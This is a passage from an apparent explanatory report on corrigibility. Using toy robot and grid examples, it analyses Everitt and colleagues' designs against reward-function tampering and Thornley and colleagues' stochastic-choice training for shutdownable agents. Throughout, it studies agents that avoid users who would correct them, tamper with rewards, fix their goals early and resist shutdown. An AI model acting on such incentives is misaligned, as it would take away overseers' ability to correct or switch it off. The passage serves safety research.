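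The result depends on what the agent assumes about its own later behaviour. If it expects to follow whatever goal it has at the time, it has a reason to protect its present goal. This is why the cook-or-wash robot preferred never hearing from its owner (valued at 60) to hearing in period 5 (valued at 54.1). In the grid with rocks and diamonds, such an agent avoids the user who would correct it and keeps collecting rocks.

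The alternative is an agent that plans as if it will control all its later actions and keep its present goal. Under this false assumption, it has no reason to block a correction or to bring one about. In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor tampers with the reward function, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. The robot would value tossing, waiting and disconnecting the telephone at 60 each. It would then behave much like the indifferent robot and have similar drawbacks, including the wall. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

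They check these claims with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each event to the events it affects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward, and even then it may not have one. If every chain from that thing to a reward passes through a later action of the agent, the only reason the agent could have to influence it is to make it more informative.

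For the original robot, the toss affects the goal, which directly affects the reward. With a counterfactual goal, none of the robot's actions affect the goal, and the owner's answer affects the reward only through what the robot does next. If the robot instead plans by its current goal, later goals don't affect any reward it plans for.

These proofs need assumptions that are easy to miss, including that the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Suppose a shop delivers free flour to any robot registered for cooking. The robot then has a reason to change its goal to cooking even if it judges everything by its present mixture, because the flour lets it do better by that mixture. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

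They also propose a combination in which the agent learns its goal through an uninfluenceable process, so it plans for the answer and has an incentive to learn it. But the agent ignores the possibility that someone will change the learning process, so it has no reason to resist such a change. The owner could therefore replace a bad learning rule after switching the robot on, which reduces the need to get everything right in advance.

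### Changing what the agent is rewarded for

Designers could also leave the learning process alone and change the objective. The following figures are calculations for the running example, not published proposals.

A shorter horizon gives the robot fewer periods in which to profit from a settled goal. But even a robot that plans for a single period gains 4 from a free coin. If fetching the coin takes one idle period, a robot that plans two periods ahead won't fetch it, because it would earn 9 with the coin and 11.4 without it. A robot that plans three periods ahead will, because it would earn 17.1 with the coin and 16.3 without it. Yet this robot would give up nothing to keep the telephone connected, because the owner's answer comes after its horizon ends. When the owner is slow to answer, shortening the horizon removes the robot's incentive to ask long before it removes its incentive to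 use the coin.

Another option is to give no reward for work done before the answer arrives. If rewards start in period 5 whatever happens, waiting and tossing the coin are both worth 59.0, so the robot gains nothing by tossing. The owner loses the compromise work, which was worth 24.6. The change works only if the start date is fixed. If rewards start as soon as the robot's goal is settled, tossing is worth 100 and waiting 59.0, which raises the pressure from 16.4 to 41.0.

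A gentler version scores everything before period 5 by the even mixture, even if the robot has already settled its goal. Compromising is then the best action during the wait, and tossing and waiting are both worth 83.6. But if the owner answers in period 1, the robot still compromises until period 5. And if the robot can use the wait to prepare for one job, an early answer of any kind becomes valuable again.

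A φ that makes the agent indifferent to when news arrives, such as a linear one, removes only the intrinsic preference for early answers. The robot that had finished its work would no longer give up 1.5 to learn its score a period sooner. The original robot's 16.4 would stay the same because it comes entirely from planning.

### Having no preference about how long a run lasts

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose a way to train agents not to resist being switched off. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. It should choose at random between trajectories of different lengths. The researchers argue that such an agent will never give anything up to make its shutdown come earlier or later.

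They trained simple agents to collect prizes in a grid with a button that delays the end of each run. The agent plays many runs that it can't tell apart. In run i, a prize of value c earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has just played two long runs gets 0.9 times the normal reward for another long run and about 1.11 times for a short one. The agent can't tell the runs apart, so it can't alternate on purpose. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and collect as much as it can at that length. The trained agents pressed the button about half the time, while ordinary agents almost always pressed it. The trained agents collected 90% of what was available for the length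 they chose, compared with 94% for ordinary agents.

This method addresses shutdown but does little to reduce the incentive to toss the coin. If the robot will be switched off after period 20 whatever it does, tossing now and waiting for the owner lead to runs of the same length, so the robot may prefer the coin as strongly as before. Thornley and colleagues deliberately keep the preference for finishing tasks sooner, through the usual discount factor. Their method would help only where settling the goal affects when the robot is shut down, for instance if the owner planned to switch off any robot still undecided.

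One could train the agent to have no preference about when its goal is settled. If it then chose at random between tossing a free coin and waiting for the owner, it would toss half the time, and the average true value would be 66.8 under a first-answer rule. It would also give up nothing to get a faster answer from the owner. Choosing at random is less harmful in the case of shutdown, where Thornley and colleagues expect that the agent would have to give something up to resist. Their argument that such an agent won't do so also depends on conditions they have not yet tested in advanced systems.

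### Learning the wrong fact

The counterfactual construction comes closest to what the owner needs, because it makes the coin useless and keeps the owner's answer valuable. But it guarantees only that the agent can't change the fact it is learning about. In Armstrong's kitchen, an infant stands to the west and an adult to the east. If the designer chooses "go west and ask" as the default policy, the robot's goal becomes whatever the infant would have said. The robot walks to the infant, follows a random answer, and expects a nominal 0.6 while the adult gets 0.225, the same as before the repair.

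The new rule also passes the strict test for belief changes, because the probability that the robot's goal matches the adult's wish is now one half whatever the robot does. Under the original rule, the robot could change that probability by choosing whom to ask. But once the robot knows what the infant would have said, it has no reason to defer to the adult, as in the problem of fully updated deference. The combined design from Everitt and colleagues would at least let the adult replace the rule, but the adult would first have to notice that the robot's goal came from an infant.
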